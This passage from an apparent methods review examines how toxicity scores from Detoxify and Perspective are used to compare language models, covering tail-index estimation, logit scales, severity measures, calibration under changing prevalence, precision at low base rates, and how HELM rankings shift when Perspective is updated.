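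In symbols, with tail index ξ and a constant σ that sets the units,

share of these outputs more than y above the cut-off = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

which becomes e^(−y/σ) when ξ is 0. With σ = 1, the share more than 5 units above the cut-off is 0.7 percent for an index of 0 and 17 percent for an index of 1. For an index of −0.25 it is zero, because the ceiling is 4 units above the cut-off.

Two models could have the same mean and the same tail average but different tail indices, and the one with the higher index would have more extreme rare outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether this happens with toxicity scores. Four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify's original model scored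 the continuations.

Zhou set the conditions for a positive result before the full runs. Two models had to be nearly equal in mean and in the average of their worst tenth. Each had to have at least 500 outputs above the cut-off, a good fit between the formula and its data, and an index that stayed about the same at nearby cut-offs. Their indices had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Three results that could easily have been published failed these conditions.

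In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent Qwen's input words. The tail index rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount. The cut-off was the top 5 percent, so each index was estimated from only 100 outputs, which was too few. Zhou's formula for the uncertainty gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference, almost as large as the difference itself. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. All the pilot conditions had passed the goodness-of-fit test, so the test did not reveal the problem.

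On the score scale, again with the top 5 percent, the four models had tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2. These values suggest very heavy tails, which is impossible because a positive index implies no upper limit and scores stop at 1. The formula also fitted badly for three of the four models.

The sigmoid is part of the reason. For low scores, s is almost exactly e^x, where x is the logit. If logits thin out at a steady rate, exponentiating them gives scores that look heavy-tailed until they approach the ceiling of 1. Near the ceiling, scores pile up and push the index down instead. Among the top 1 percent of Mistral-Nemo's outputs, about 300 texts, 14 percent scored above 0.9, and the index fell to −1.01. When Zhou converted the scores to logits, the apparent heavy tails disappeared. The indices for the top 1 percent lay between −0.18 and 0, and the formula fitted all four models.

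Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five cut-offs, from the top 5 percent to the top 1 percent. One of these 30 comparisons, Qwen against Llama-3.1-8B at the top 3 percent, met every condition except stability. The two models differed by 0.139, but Qwen's own index had a standard deviation of 0.17 across cut-offs, so the difference was smaller than the variation in one model's index.

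In the final comparison, at the top 1 percent, no pair of models passed. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were close enough in mean and tail average to test the idea, and their indices differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Mistral-Nemo's mean and tail average differed from the other models' by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8, so these ordinary measures already distinguished it.

This null result is weaker than the rest of the study. Zhou chose the final cut-off after seeing the data, and acknowledges that in simulations a true difference of exactly 0.10 passed only about 46 percent of the time. The sample is also small, since one percent of 30,000 is 300 outputs, below Zhou's own minimum of 500. By Zhou's formula, a standard test with 300 outputs per model has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.23 or larger. The study could therefore miss a noticeable difference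 in tail index between two of these models. It has much stronger evidence that tail indices computed from raw scores are unreliable.

Zhou also tried a scorer that measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The formula fitted none of the models with this scorer, because the highest-scoring texts included program code and other oddities, so the result provides no evidence either way.

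### A higher logit need not mean a worse text

The logit scale repairs the tail index, but it doesn't turn Detoxify into a measure of severity. Zhou gives three examples of Mistral-Nemo's highest-scoring outputs:

| Text | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A football fan's rant about a losing team | 0.9951 | 5.31 |
| A character in a story announcing a murder | 0.9956 | 5.42 |
| A report of passengers swearing at a driver | 0.9978 | 6.12 |

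The three texts have nearly identical scores, but their logits are further apart, and the odds for the passengers' quarrel are twice those for the murder announcement. There is no evidence that this order reflects severity, and many readers would probably rank the murder announcement first. All three texts repeat the same swear word, which may account for most of Detoxify's scores.

A user in the GitHub discussion asked whether Detoxify's scores represent how toxic a comment is, and a maintainer replied that they are probability scores. Taking a logarithm cannot restore the information about severity that the training labels left out.

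A severity scale needs different questions. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had more than 11,000 people rate 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, which ran from whether a comment was respectful to whether it supported genocide. They then fitted a *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing:

ln(odds of one answer against the next milder one) = θ − δ − α − τ

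Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is, α is how much it takes for this rater to call something hateful, and τ is the extra step between the two answers. This is also a logit scale, but unlike Detoxify's logits, its logits describe people's answers to questions of increasing severity. A comment moves up the scale when people agree with worse descriptions of it, after allowing for how strict each rater is.

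Jigsaw's toxicity score had a correlation of 0.655 with this scale, while models that Kennedy and colleagues trained to predict it reached about 0.84. A toxicity score thus contains information about severity but misses a good deal. The shortfall may arise partly because hate speech and toxicity differ, and partly because a score bounded between 0 and 1 is rarely linearly related to an unbounded scale.

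Even on a scale designed to measure severity, distances are less reliable than order. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) rebuilt the hate speech scale using nine language models as raters. The new scale ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human one (rank correlation 0.916), but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart than on the human scale.

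Jigsaw treated severity as a separate task and held another Kaggle contest for it. Entrants had to rank comments "from innocuous to outrageous" (SJSU, *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*). Raters saw two comments at a time and picked the worse one. *Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022) reports that the winning entry agreed with the raters on 81.39 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

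They trained BERT, the base network of Detoxify's original model, on the Wikipedia comments from the first contest, after combining the six labels into a single number with hand-chosen weights (12 for severe toxicity, 4 for plain toxicity). It agreed with the raters on 78.79 percent of pairs. This is encouraging for scorers like Detoxify, since ordinary toxicity labels, suitably weighted, can evidently teach a network much of what people mean by "worse". But the figure is an average over pairs from the whole range of comments, so it offers little support for ranking three texts whose scores lie within 0.003 of each other.

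### Differences near the floor

Most outputs of current chatbots score near 0, where the logit scale magnifies small differences, as it does near 1. The training loss is a reason to distrust the order of scores there. For a harmless comment with score s, the loss is −ln(1 − s), so lowering the score from 0.003 to 0.0005 reduces the loss by only 0.0025, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 3.9, over 1,500 times as much. Training therefore does almost nothing to determine which of two plainly harmless texts should score lower, and the order may instead depend on style, such as informal wording or addressing the reader directly. Yet 0.003 and 0.0005 differ by 1.8 in logit, which can dominate a comparison of mean logits between two models that never write anything toxic.

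Mean scores are less sensitive to this, but one or two high-scoring texts can noticeably change them. In Zhou's pilot, Qwen's mean score was 0.0027 without noise and 0.0027, 0.0022 and 0.0028 at three increasing noise levels. The highest mean is 27 percent above the lowest, which would look like a real difference between two models. But with 2,000 outputs, one extra text scoring close to 1 adds 0.0005 to the mean, so one or two such texts could account for the whole range. So could a small shift in the style of hundreds of harmless texts.

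A researcher can help separate the two explanations by leaving out every output that scores above, say, 0.1 and comparing the models again. If the gap between the models remains, it comes from texts that the scorer rates as very unlikely to be toxic. If the gap disappears, it comes from a few high-scoring texts, which the researcher can read.

### Mean, tail average and flag rate together

No single summary distinguishes all the cases that matter. These three models have the same mean score:

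| 100 outputs | Mean | Tail average, worst tenth | Flag rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0.99, 98 at 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 4 at 0.51, 96 at 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 100 at 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0% |

The tail average separates the model with uniformly low scores from the other two, but only the flag rate separates those two from each other. By flag rate alone, the model with four borderline outputs would look twice as toxic as the one with two extreme outputs, and raising the threshold to 0.6 would reverse their order.

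Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, give a practical reason to look beyond the mean. A developer who chooses a chatbot's instructions by their average performance may pick ones that work well for most users but produce very toxic answers for a few. In their example, an organisation wants at least 92.5 percent of outputs to score below 0.05. This limits the flag rate to 7.5 percent at a threshold of 0.05, and their method estimates with a stated confidence whether a set of instructions will meet that limit.

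Rankings can also hide how bad a model's worst outputs are. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure et al., 2023) compared 12 models on how well they followed instructions. Leaderboards such as HELM's often use the *mean win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, which doesn't measure how badly it loses the others. The paper also used *second-order stochastic dominance*, by which one model beats another if it has the better tail average at every cut-off, from the very worst outputs to the whole set. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by second-order stochastic dominance.

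Their toxicity results make a weaker case for tail measures, because first-order and second-order dominance put the models in the same order. They scored about 200,000 continuations from each of five models with Perspective. The ranking was the same whether they used −ln(s) or replaced each score with its rank among the outputs of all the models, which no increasing rescaling can change. The choice of text to score mattered more than the scale. Falcon 40B came fourth when Perspective scored only the continuations and second when it scored each continuation together with its prompt.

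A tail average depends on the scale, just as a mean does. On the score scale, the average over the worst tenth is 0.20 for model A and 0.01 for model B. On the logit scale, the averages are −4.61 and −4.60, which makes B very slightly worse. The score scale is better here because, if the scorer is calibrated, the tail average on that scale is the share of the worst tenth that people would call toxic.

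The size of the tail matters too. In Zhou's pilot without noise, Qwen's worst tenth averaged only 0.021 and accounted for about three quarters of the total score. When toxic outputs are this rare, most of the worst tenth is harmless, and its average is mostly the overall mean on a larger scale. The worst 1 percent would be more informative but needs many more outputs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports a flag rate, the highest score and the mean of the 50 most toxic outputs. The combination is sensible within one experiment, but the last two figures tend to rise with the number of outputs, so they are hard to compare across studies.

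Ordinary sampling is inadequate for very rare outputs, whichever summary a researcher uses. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only about a 5 percent chance of producing any. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that such answers will still occur when people query models billions of times a day. Its method samples from a version of the model altered to produce harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration mathematically. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, though it still needs a way to decide which answers count as harmful.

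## Whether a score matches how often people call a text toxic

A mean score estimates the share of toxic outputs only if the scorer is calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the texts it scores at 0.8 are labelled toxic. Researchers have tested this for Perspective and found large errors in both directions. There appears to be no published test for Detoxify.

### Three readings of 0.8

A toxicity score of 0.8 could mean that eight in ten readers would call the text toxic, that the classifier assigns an 80 percent probability to "toxic" being the correct label, or that the text is severely toxic.

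The first two readings give different scores when readers disagree. For example, if four people rate each text and at least two votes are needed for a "toxic" label, a text that 60 percent of people call toxic would ideally score 0.60 on the first reading and 0.82 on the second. Neither number measures severity, since readers could split 60 to 40 over a crude joke or a veiled threat.

Perspective's documentation mostly treats the score as a share of readers. The Perspective API home page describes it as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a software project's copy of Jigsaw's developer documentation, three to ten raters tag each training comment, and a comment that six out of ten tag as toxic gets the label 0.6. Jigsaw tells moderators that if a comment scores 0.9, nine people in ten would consider it toxic. But the same documentation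 describes the model as uncertain about comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7. This treats the score as the model's confidence, which differs from the share of readers because a classifier can be quite certain that readers will split evenly. Google's technical definition of the service, dated November 2019, also states that probability scores "indicate level of confidence in the attribute label".

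Detoxify's maintainers describe its scores only as probability scores, similar to Perspective's. Unitary trained the original model on yes/no labels, so that model's scores, at least, are better read as confidence that a text is toxic than as the share of people who would call it toxic.

The maintainers suggested a threshold of 0.7 as a starting point, for users to adjust to their purpose and to how many false alarms or misses they can tolerate. Jigsaw recommended that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, and that researchers filtering training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM use 0.5, which is lower than any of these.

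Neither developer describes the score as a measure of severity. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) adds that a score twice as high doesn't mean a text is twice as likely to be abusive or that the abuse is twice as strong.

### A calibration test on 1,000 texts

To test calibration, a researcher has people label a sample of texts, sorts the texts into bins by score, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share that people called toxic. Here is an invented example:

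| Score range | Texts | Mean score | Called toxic | Share toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 70 | 0.90 | 49 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Plotting the share of texts that people call toxic against the mean score gives a *reliability curve*, also called a calibration curve. A calibrated scorer's curve follows the diagonal. Here the curve lies below the diagonal everywhere, so the scores are too high.

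*Expected calibration error* condenses the curve into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × |mean score − share toxic|

For the table, this is 0.141. Because every gap is in the same direction, 0.141 is also the difference between the mean score of all 1,000 texts (0.244) and the true share of toxic ones (0.103). Someone who used the mean score to estimate prevalence would report more than twice the true figure.

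When most texts are harmless, a low expected calibration error can hide large errors in the high scores. Suppose 990 of a chatbot's 1,000 outputs score 0.01, and 1 percent of them are toxic, which matches the score. The other ten outputs score 0.9, but only one of them is toxic. The expected calibration error is still just 0.008. A well-calibrated scorer may also be unable to tell toxic texts from harmless ones. If 10 percent of texts are toxic, a program that gives every text a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

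### Repairing the scores

A researcher can use the labelled sample to convert each score into a better estimate. The simplest method replaces each score with the share of texts in its bin that were labelled toxic, so any text scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.30.

*Isotonic regression* adds the condition that a higher score never gets a lower estimate. It fits the step function that comes closest to the labels under that condition, merging neighbouring bins whose estimates are out of order. If 9 of 150 texts in one bin were toxic (0.06) but only 4 of 100 in the next bin up (0.04), it would give all 250 texts the pooled value, 13/250 or 0.052.

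*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead. In its usual form for neural networks, it takes the logit x and computes

new logit = a·x + b

with a and b chosen to fit the labels. In the example, a = 1.25 and b = −1.9 turn scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.05, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.70, close to the observed shares. Two parameters need far fewer labels than a staircase, but the result is poor if the true curve has another shape.

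*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a single parameter, T. When T is above 1, scores move towards 0.5, which helps if a network's high scores are too high and its low scores too low. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so it stays at 0.5 whatever T is. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct the scores in the example, where texts scored 0.5 are toxic only 15 percent of the time.

None of these methods makes the scorer better at separating toxic texts from harmless ones. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope a keep the texts in the same order, and isotonic regression can only add ties. All three can still change which of two language models has the higher mean score.

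### How Perspective can be both calibrated and uncalibrated

Published descriptions of Perspective seem to contradict each other on whether its scores are calibrated. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) use Perspective to search for prompts that provoke toxic answers from language models. Citing the RealToxicityPrompts paper, they write that Jigsaw calibrated the service with isotonic regression, so its scores are meaningful as confidence levels. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated and argue that they don't correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters. They cite a 2017 note in which Jigsaw describes normalising the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

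Both can be right, because a scorer is calibrated only for a particular collection of texts. If Jigsaw fitted an isotonic regression to a half-toxic dataset, a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance that a text from that dataset was toxic. The same score would mean a different chance in a comment section where one comment in twenty is toxic. Google doesn't generally recommend the percentile score, which the service could also return, because it depends on the dataset used for normalisation, and a probability score fitted to one dataset has the same weakness.

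Jigsaw probably had a practical reason for the procedure. Vidgen and colleagues thought it was mainly meant to keep 0.8 a useful threshold for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model. A dataset in which half the texts are toxic is adequate for that, since moderators need a consistent threshold but not an exact probability.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a score

The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the prevalence, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) describe how often toxic and non-toxic texts get the score s. Among texts with score s, the odds of being toxic are

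odds = (f₁(s)/f₀(s)) × (π/(1 − π))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

logit of the true probability = ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) + ln(π/(1 − π))

The first term depends only on the scores that toxic and non-toxic texts receive, and the second only on how common toxic texts are. If prevalence changes but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, every logit shifts by the same amount.

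In a half-toxic dataset the second term is ln(1), which is zero. Where 1 percent of texts are toxic, it is ln(1/99), or about −4.6. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, which becomes −2.4, or a probability of about 8 percent. The table gives the true probability for other scores, again assuming a scorer calibrated on a half-toxic set:

| Score | 50% of texts toxic | 20% toxic | 8% toxic | 1% toxic |
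|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 37% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 69% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 90% | 50% |

When 1 percent of texts are toxic, a text must score 0.99 to have an even chance of being toxic. For chatbots that rarely write anything toxic, the prevalence is as low as in the right-hand column, or lower.

The calculation fails if the texts themselves differ in kind from those in the calibration set. Some harmless comments in that set contain swearing. If a chatbot's harmless outputs never did, fewer of them would score 0.9 by mistake, and people would judge more than 8 percent of outputs with that score to be toxic. If the chatbot often quoted users' insults to object to them, the share would probably be below 8 percent.

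### Two samples of tweets, two opposite errors

Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective on tweets to and about candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. From 8.93 million tweets they drew 1,000, taking 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores, and five trained annotators labelled them using Perspective's definition of toxicity. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 20 percent chance of being labelled toxic by most of the annotators. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899.

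The majority vote doesn't explain the gap. The sample was spread evenly over the scale, so its mean score was about 0.5. If a score were the share of readers who would call a text toxic, the average annotator would have called about 500 tweets toxic. The five annotators each called between 12 and 103 toxic. All five had spent weeks annotating hateful content for other projects, which may have made them harder to shock than ordinary readers.

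Calibration on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic could alone produce an error this large. If about 10 percent of the election tweets were toxic, the formula above would turn a score of 0.7 into 0.2.

Vidgen and colleagues then corrected the scores in two ways, with isotonic regression and with a smooth curve that also gave a range of uncertainty. The two methods gave very similar results. On tweets held back from the fitting, the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between score and label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Most of that improvement may come from lowering all the scores. If 10 percent of tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a score of 0.1 would give a Brier score of 0.09. The curve's uncertainty was greatest for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most. By 1,000 labels, additional labels were adding little precision.

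A similar test in Spanish gave nearly the opposite result. *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024) used 1,000 tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile, spread evenly over five score ranges. Human coders judged every tweet that scored above 0.70 to be toxic, but only 54 percent of the toxic tweets scored that high. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 caught 80 percent of them, and 97.5 percent of the flagged tweets were still toxic. González-Bustamante concluded that the scores were too stringent.

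The published error rates imply that about 53 percent of the Spanish-language sample was toxic, which is close to its mean score of roughly 0.5. The British annotators, whose sample had the same design, called at most 10 percent toxic. Language, topic and the version of Perspective all differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. The instructions may have contributed, because González-Bustamante's coders had to choose between "toxic" and "non-toxic", with the latter described as civil or nice comments. A coder who found a tweet rude but tolerable had little choice but to call it toxic.

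### From one month of labels to a year of estimates

Labelling a new sample for every collection of texts is expensive. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, studied what a researcher must assume to reuse old labels. They used human labels for comments from August 2021 to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube each week of 2022.

Each day, the researchers took the 1,000 news links that drew the most engagement on Facebook and on Twitter, kept those about subjects such as politics and economics, and collected comments on those stories from all three platforms. For each story they took an equal number of comments from each platform, so that a platform wouldn't look more toxic just because controversial stories were more popular there. The 2022 data covered 15,564 stories and roughly 4,000 to 6,000 comments per platform per day.

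To check calibration, they chose about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. They used Perspective's scores to include more of the rare high-scoring comments than a random sample would contain. This doesn't distort the reliability curve, because they still chose comments at random within each score range. Five crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled each comment by Perspective's definition, and the comment received the label most of them chose.

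In May 2022 Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick therefore treated the versions before and after the change as two classifiers, and used Platt scaling on the same labelled comments to fit a curve to each. On both curves, the proportion of comments that were toxic was always lower than the score, so fewer than half of the comments scored 0.5 were toxic. The later version's curve was higher, because a comment that still got a given score after the general drop was more likely to be toxic. Any normalisation Jigsaw applied didn't keep the meaning of a score stable through this update. The curves also differed by platform, with a comment scored 0.5 more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

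Extrapolating from August 2021 to a week in 2022 requires assuming either a *stable calibration curve* or *stable class-conditional densities*. A stable calibration curve means that a comment scored 0.8 is as likely to be toxic as it was before. Stable class-conditional densities mean that toxic comments and non-toxic comments each keep the same distribution of scores as before. The prevalence formula above assumes stable densities.

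A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a scorer gives only two scores, high and low, and people have labelled 1,000 comments:

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-toxic | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

In a later week, 30 percent of comments get a high score, up from 17 percent. If the curve is stable, 47 percent of high-scoring comments and 2.4 percent of low-scoring ones are still toxic, so the prevalence of toxic comments is 0.30 × 0.47 + 0.70 × 0.024, or about 16 percent. If the densities are stable instead, 80 percent of toxic comments and 10 percent of non-toxic ones still get a high score. The prevalence π then satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.30, so it is about 29 percent.

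If only 5 percent of comments get a high score, assuming a stable curve gives an estimate that 4.6 percent are toxic. Assuming stable densities gives a negative estimate, which the researcher has to report as zero. In general, assuming a stable curve dampens changes in the scores, and assuming stable densities amplifies them.

Which assumption is more plausible depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A product reviewer forms an opinion before writing, so reviewers with the same opinion should keep writing similar texts, which suggests stable densities. Whether other people find the review helpful depends on its words. Readers also judge a comment's toxicity by its words, which favours a stable curve. The curve can still move, because different kinds of text can share a score. If half the comments scored 0.8 are real insults and half are friendly swearing,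 the curve will move when friendly swearing becomes more common.

Wu and Resnick ran simulations in which they knew the true prevalence. They used a strong scorer, which separated the two classes well, and a weak one, which did not:

| What really stayed stable | Scorer | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
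| Densities | weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Both scorers gave accurate estimates when the assumption was right, but a wrong assumption put the strong scorer off by a few points and made the weak scorer useless. A high AUC is therefore valuable for estimating prevalence because it limits the error from a wrong assumption, but it is not evidence of calibration.

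Of the real comments, Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.93 percent were toxic on YouTube, 9.39 percent on Twitter and 7.75 percent on Reddit. Averaging the raw scores gave far too high a figure for all three platforms. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter's estimate was higher than Reddit's if the calibration curve was assumed to be stable, but lower if the class-conditional densities were assumed to be stable instead.

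Jigsaw changed its software in May 2022, and the actual comments are unlikely to have changed suddenly and permanently in the same week. Estimates that assumed stable densities dropped sharply after the update, while those that assumed a stable curve moved only slightly. This favours the stable curve, but only indirectly, because nobody labelled comments from 2022 to check the estimates. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the later period, or running two independent scorers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree.

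They first advise against relying on any estimate of prevalence without some human labels for the texts in question. They add that if a researcher needs only one estimate for one collection, the scorer is of limited use, and labels for a random sample may be enough. If a score of 0.5 means different things on YouTube and Reddit, it may also mean different things for two chatbots with different styles, so a researcher who compares them needs labels for both.

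### What this implies for Detoxify

Without a direct test, the evidence about Detoxify's calibration is only indirect. Its training loss rewards scores that match the average label, so it may be roughly calibrated on comments like those in its training data. However, Wu and Resnick cite earlier findings that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. The score of 0.997 for the "stupid essay" sentence looks overconfident, but one text can't show whether Detoxify is calibrated, because calibration is measured over groups of texts.

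Suppose Detoxify's unbiased model were perfectly calibrated on Civil Comments, where about 8 percent of comments are toxic. If a chatbot's outputs are toxic 1 percent of the time, the prevalence formula gives an output scoring 0.9 about a 51 percent chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.7 a 21 percent chance. These chances are closer to the scores than they would be for a scorer calibrated on a half-toxic set, but most outputs scoring just above the suggested threshold of 0.7 would still be harmless.

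Anyone with a few hundred labelled chatbot outputs could measure how often people call a text toxic at different Detoxify scores. Since Detoxify's weights are public, the result would stay valid as long as people used the same copy on similar texts, which was never true of Perspective.

### High accuracy, low precision

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are in fact toxic, and it falls as toxic texts become rarer. With prevalence π,

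precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

*Accuracy*, the share of all texts that the scorer classifies correctly, can rise at the same time. Take again a scorer with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent:

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 93.5% |
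| 1% | 5.8% | 14% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 95% |

The last two rows could represent two chatbots, one of which writes toxic text ten times as often as the other. Their flag rates are close, at 5.8 and 5.1 percent, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The order would reverse if the scorer wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of the less toxic chatbot's harmless outputs.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found low precision of this kind on real forums. The study covered communities devoted to otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women, and two general gaming communities for comparison. Two experienced players labelled 2,053 Reddit posts, 4.5 percent of them as toxic. Perspective classified 93 percent of the posts correctly, but only 25 percent of the posts it flagged were toxic (its precision), and it flagged only 39 percent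 of the toxic posts (its sensitivity).

A program that flagged nothing would have been 95.5 percent accurate on these mostly English posts. COLD, a classifier built for Chinese text, flagged almost nothing. It detected none of the toxic posts, but its accuracy was 95 percent, higher than Perspective's.

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.20 because it gave the best balance of precision and sensitivity on these very posts, so results on new posts would probably be somewhat worse. But they also used a narrower definition of toxicity than Perspective's suggests. Swearing or strong dissatisfaction with a game counted only if the post also insulted, threatened or harassed someone, including a fictional character. Some of Perspective's false alarms may therefore be posts that other raters would have called toxic.

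A classifier can avoid low precision even when toxic posts are rare. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a general language model, instructions and five worked examples, and it reached 78 percent for both precision and sensitivity on the same Reddit posts. By the formula above, its false positive rate was about 1 percent, compared with about 5 or 6 percent for Perspective.

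## Whether model rankings survive a different scorer, version or threshold

One way to test a ranking is to change the scorer, its version or the threshold while keeping the models' outputs fixed. If two models then swap places, that change must be responsible. Researchers have tried all three changes, and large gaps between models have mostly survived, while gaps of a few hundredths often have not.

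### The same text, scored in 2020 and 2023

Gehman and colleagues scored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49 percent fall, although these counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The original dataset had 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by 2023 the top quarter held 5,228 and the bottom quarter 48,600.

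Many of these changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, which the old version had missed. The newer version of Perspective was therefore probably the better classifier, which would help moderators. But an improvement in the scorer disrupts a researcher's comparison of new and old results as much as a new fault would.

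Re-scoring the same GPT-3 continuations of toxic prompts with the updated Perspective lowered their expected maximum toxicity from 0.75 to 0.62, according to Pozzobon's summary of the study. That drop is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the five models in the original results, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 on these prompts. A researcher who scored a new model at 0.65 in 2023 and compared it with the published 0.75 would have thought it much safer than GPT-3, when it was slightly more toxic than GPT-3's 0.62 under the same version of Perspective.

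Researchers often mixed versions less obviously, by keeping the published scores of the prompts and scoring only their own models' continuations. The prompts' toxicity labels then came from the 2020 version and the continuations' scores from a later one. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the prompts as well, the toxicity figures rose again, especially for toxic prompts. This was probably because harmless prompts such as the football sentence had left the toxic group, and models wrote more toxic text in response to the prompts that remained.

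### How far HELM's models moved

HELM added models over several months and kept each one's original scores. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored continuations of all 37 models. On toxic prompts, the share of flagged continuations changed for 13 models, causing 24 rank changes. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, causing 21 rank changes. Scores for the most recently added models stayed the same.

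These are some of the moves in flagged share, with the least toxic model ranked first:

| Model | Share before | Share after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic's model | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |

Text-curie-001 rose 12 places because its flagged share fell by 0.017. Anthropic's model dropped five places when its share changed by 0.002, and text-davinci-002 dropped three although its share did not change. The ranks were this sensitive because the models' shares were so close, with the 18 models from 17th to 34th place all between 0.083 and 0.101 after re-scoring.

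Sampling error alone could have reordered many models in the middle of HELM's ranking, even before Perspective changed. HELM used 1,000 prompts and five continuations of each. If about 22 percent of the prompts were toxic, as in the full dataset, each model's share rests on roughly 1,100 continuations. The difference between two models near 0.09 then has a standard error of about 0.012, which is two thirds of the gap between 17th and 34th place.

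The top of the table looks much more stable, but this may partly reflect how HELM counted continuations. Models from the company Cohere stayed among the ten least toxic on every measure, with flagged shares of only about 0.02. HELM counted identical continuations once but still divided by five, and its default settings could make some models write the same continuation five times. For most of the Cohere models, the flagged share is almost exactly a fifth of the share of prompts with at least one flag (0.018 against 0.090, for example), which is the pattern five identical continuations would produce. If every continuation were counted, these models' shares would be about 0.07 to 0.11, much like those in the middle of the table. Re-scoring with another version of Perspective cannot reveal this fault, because the counting rule stays the same.

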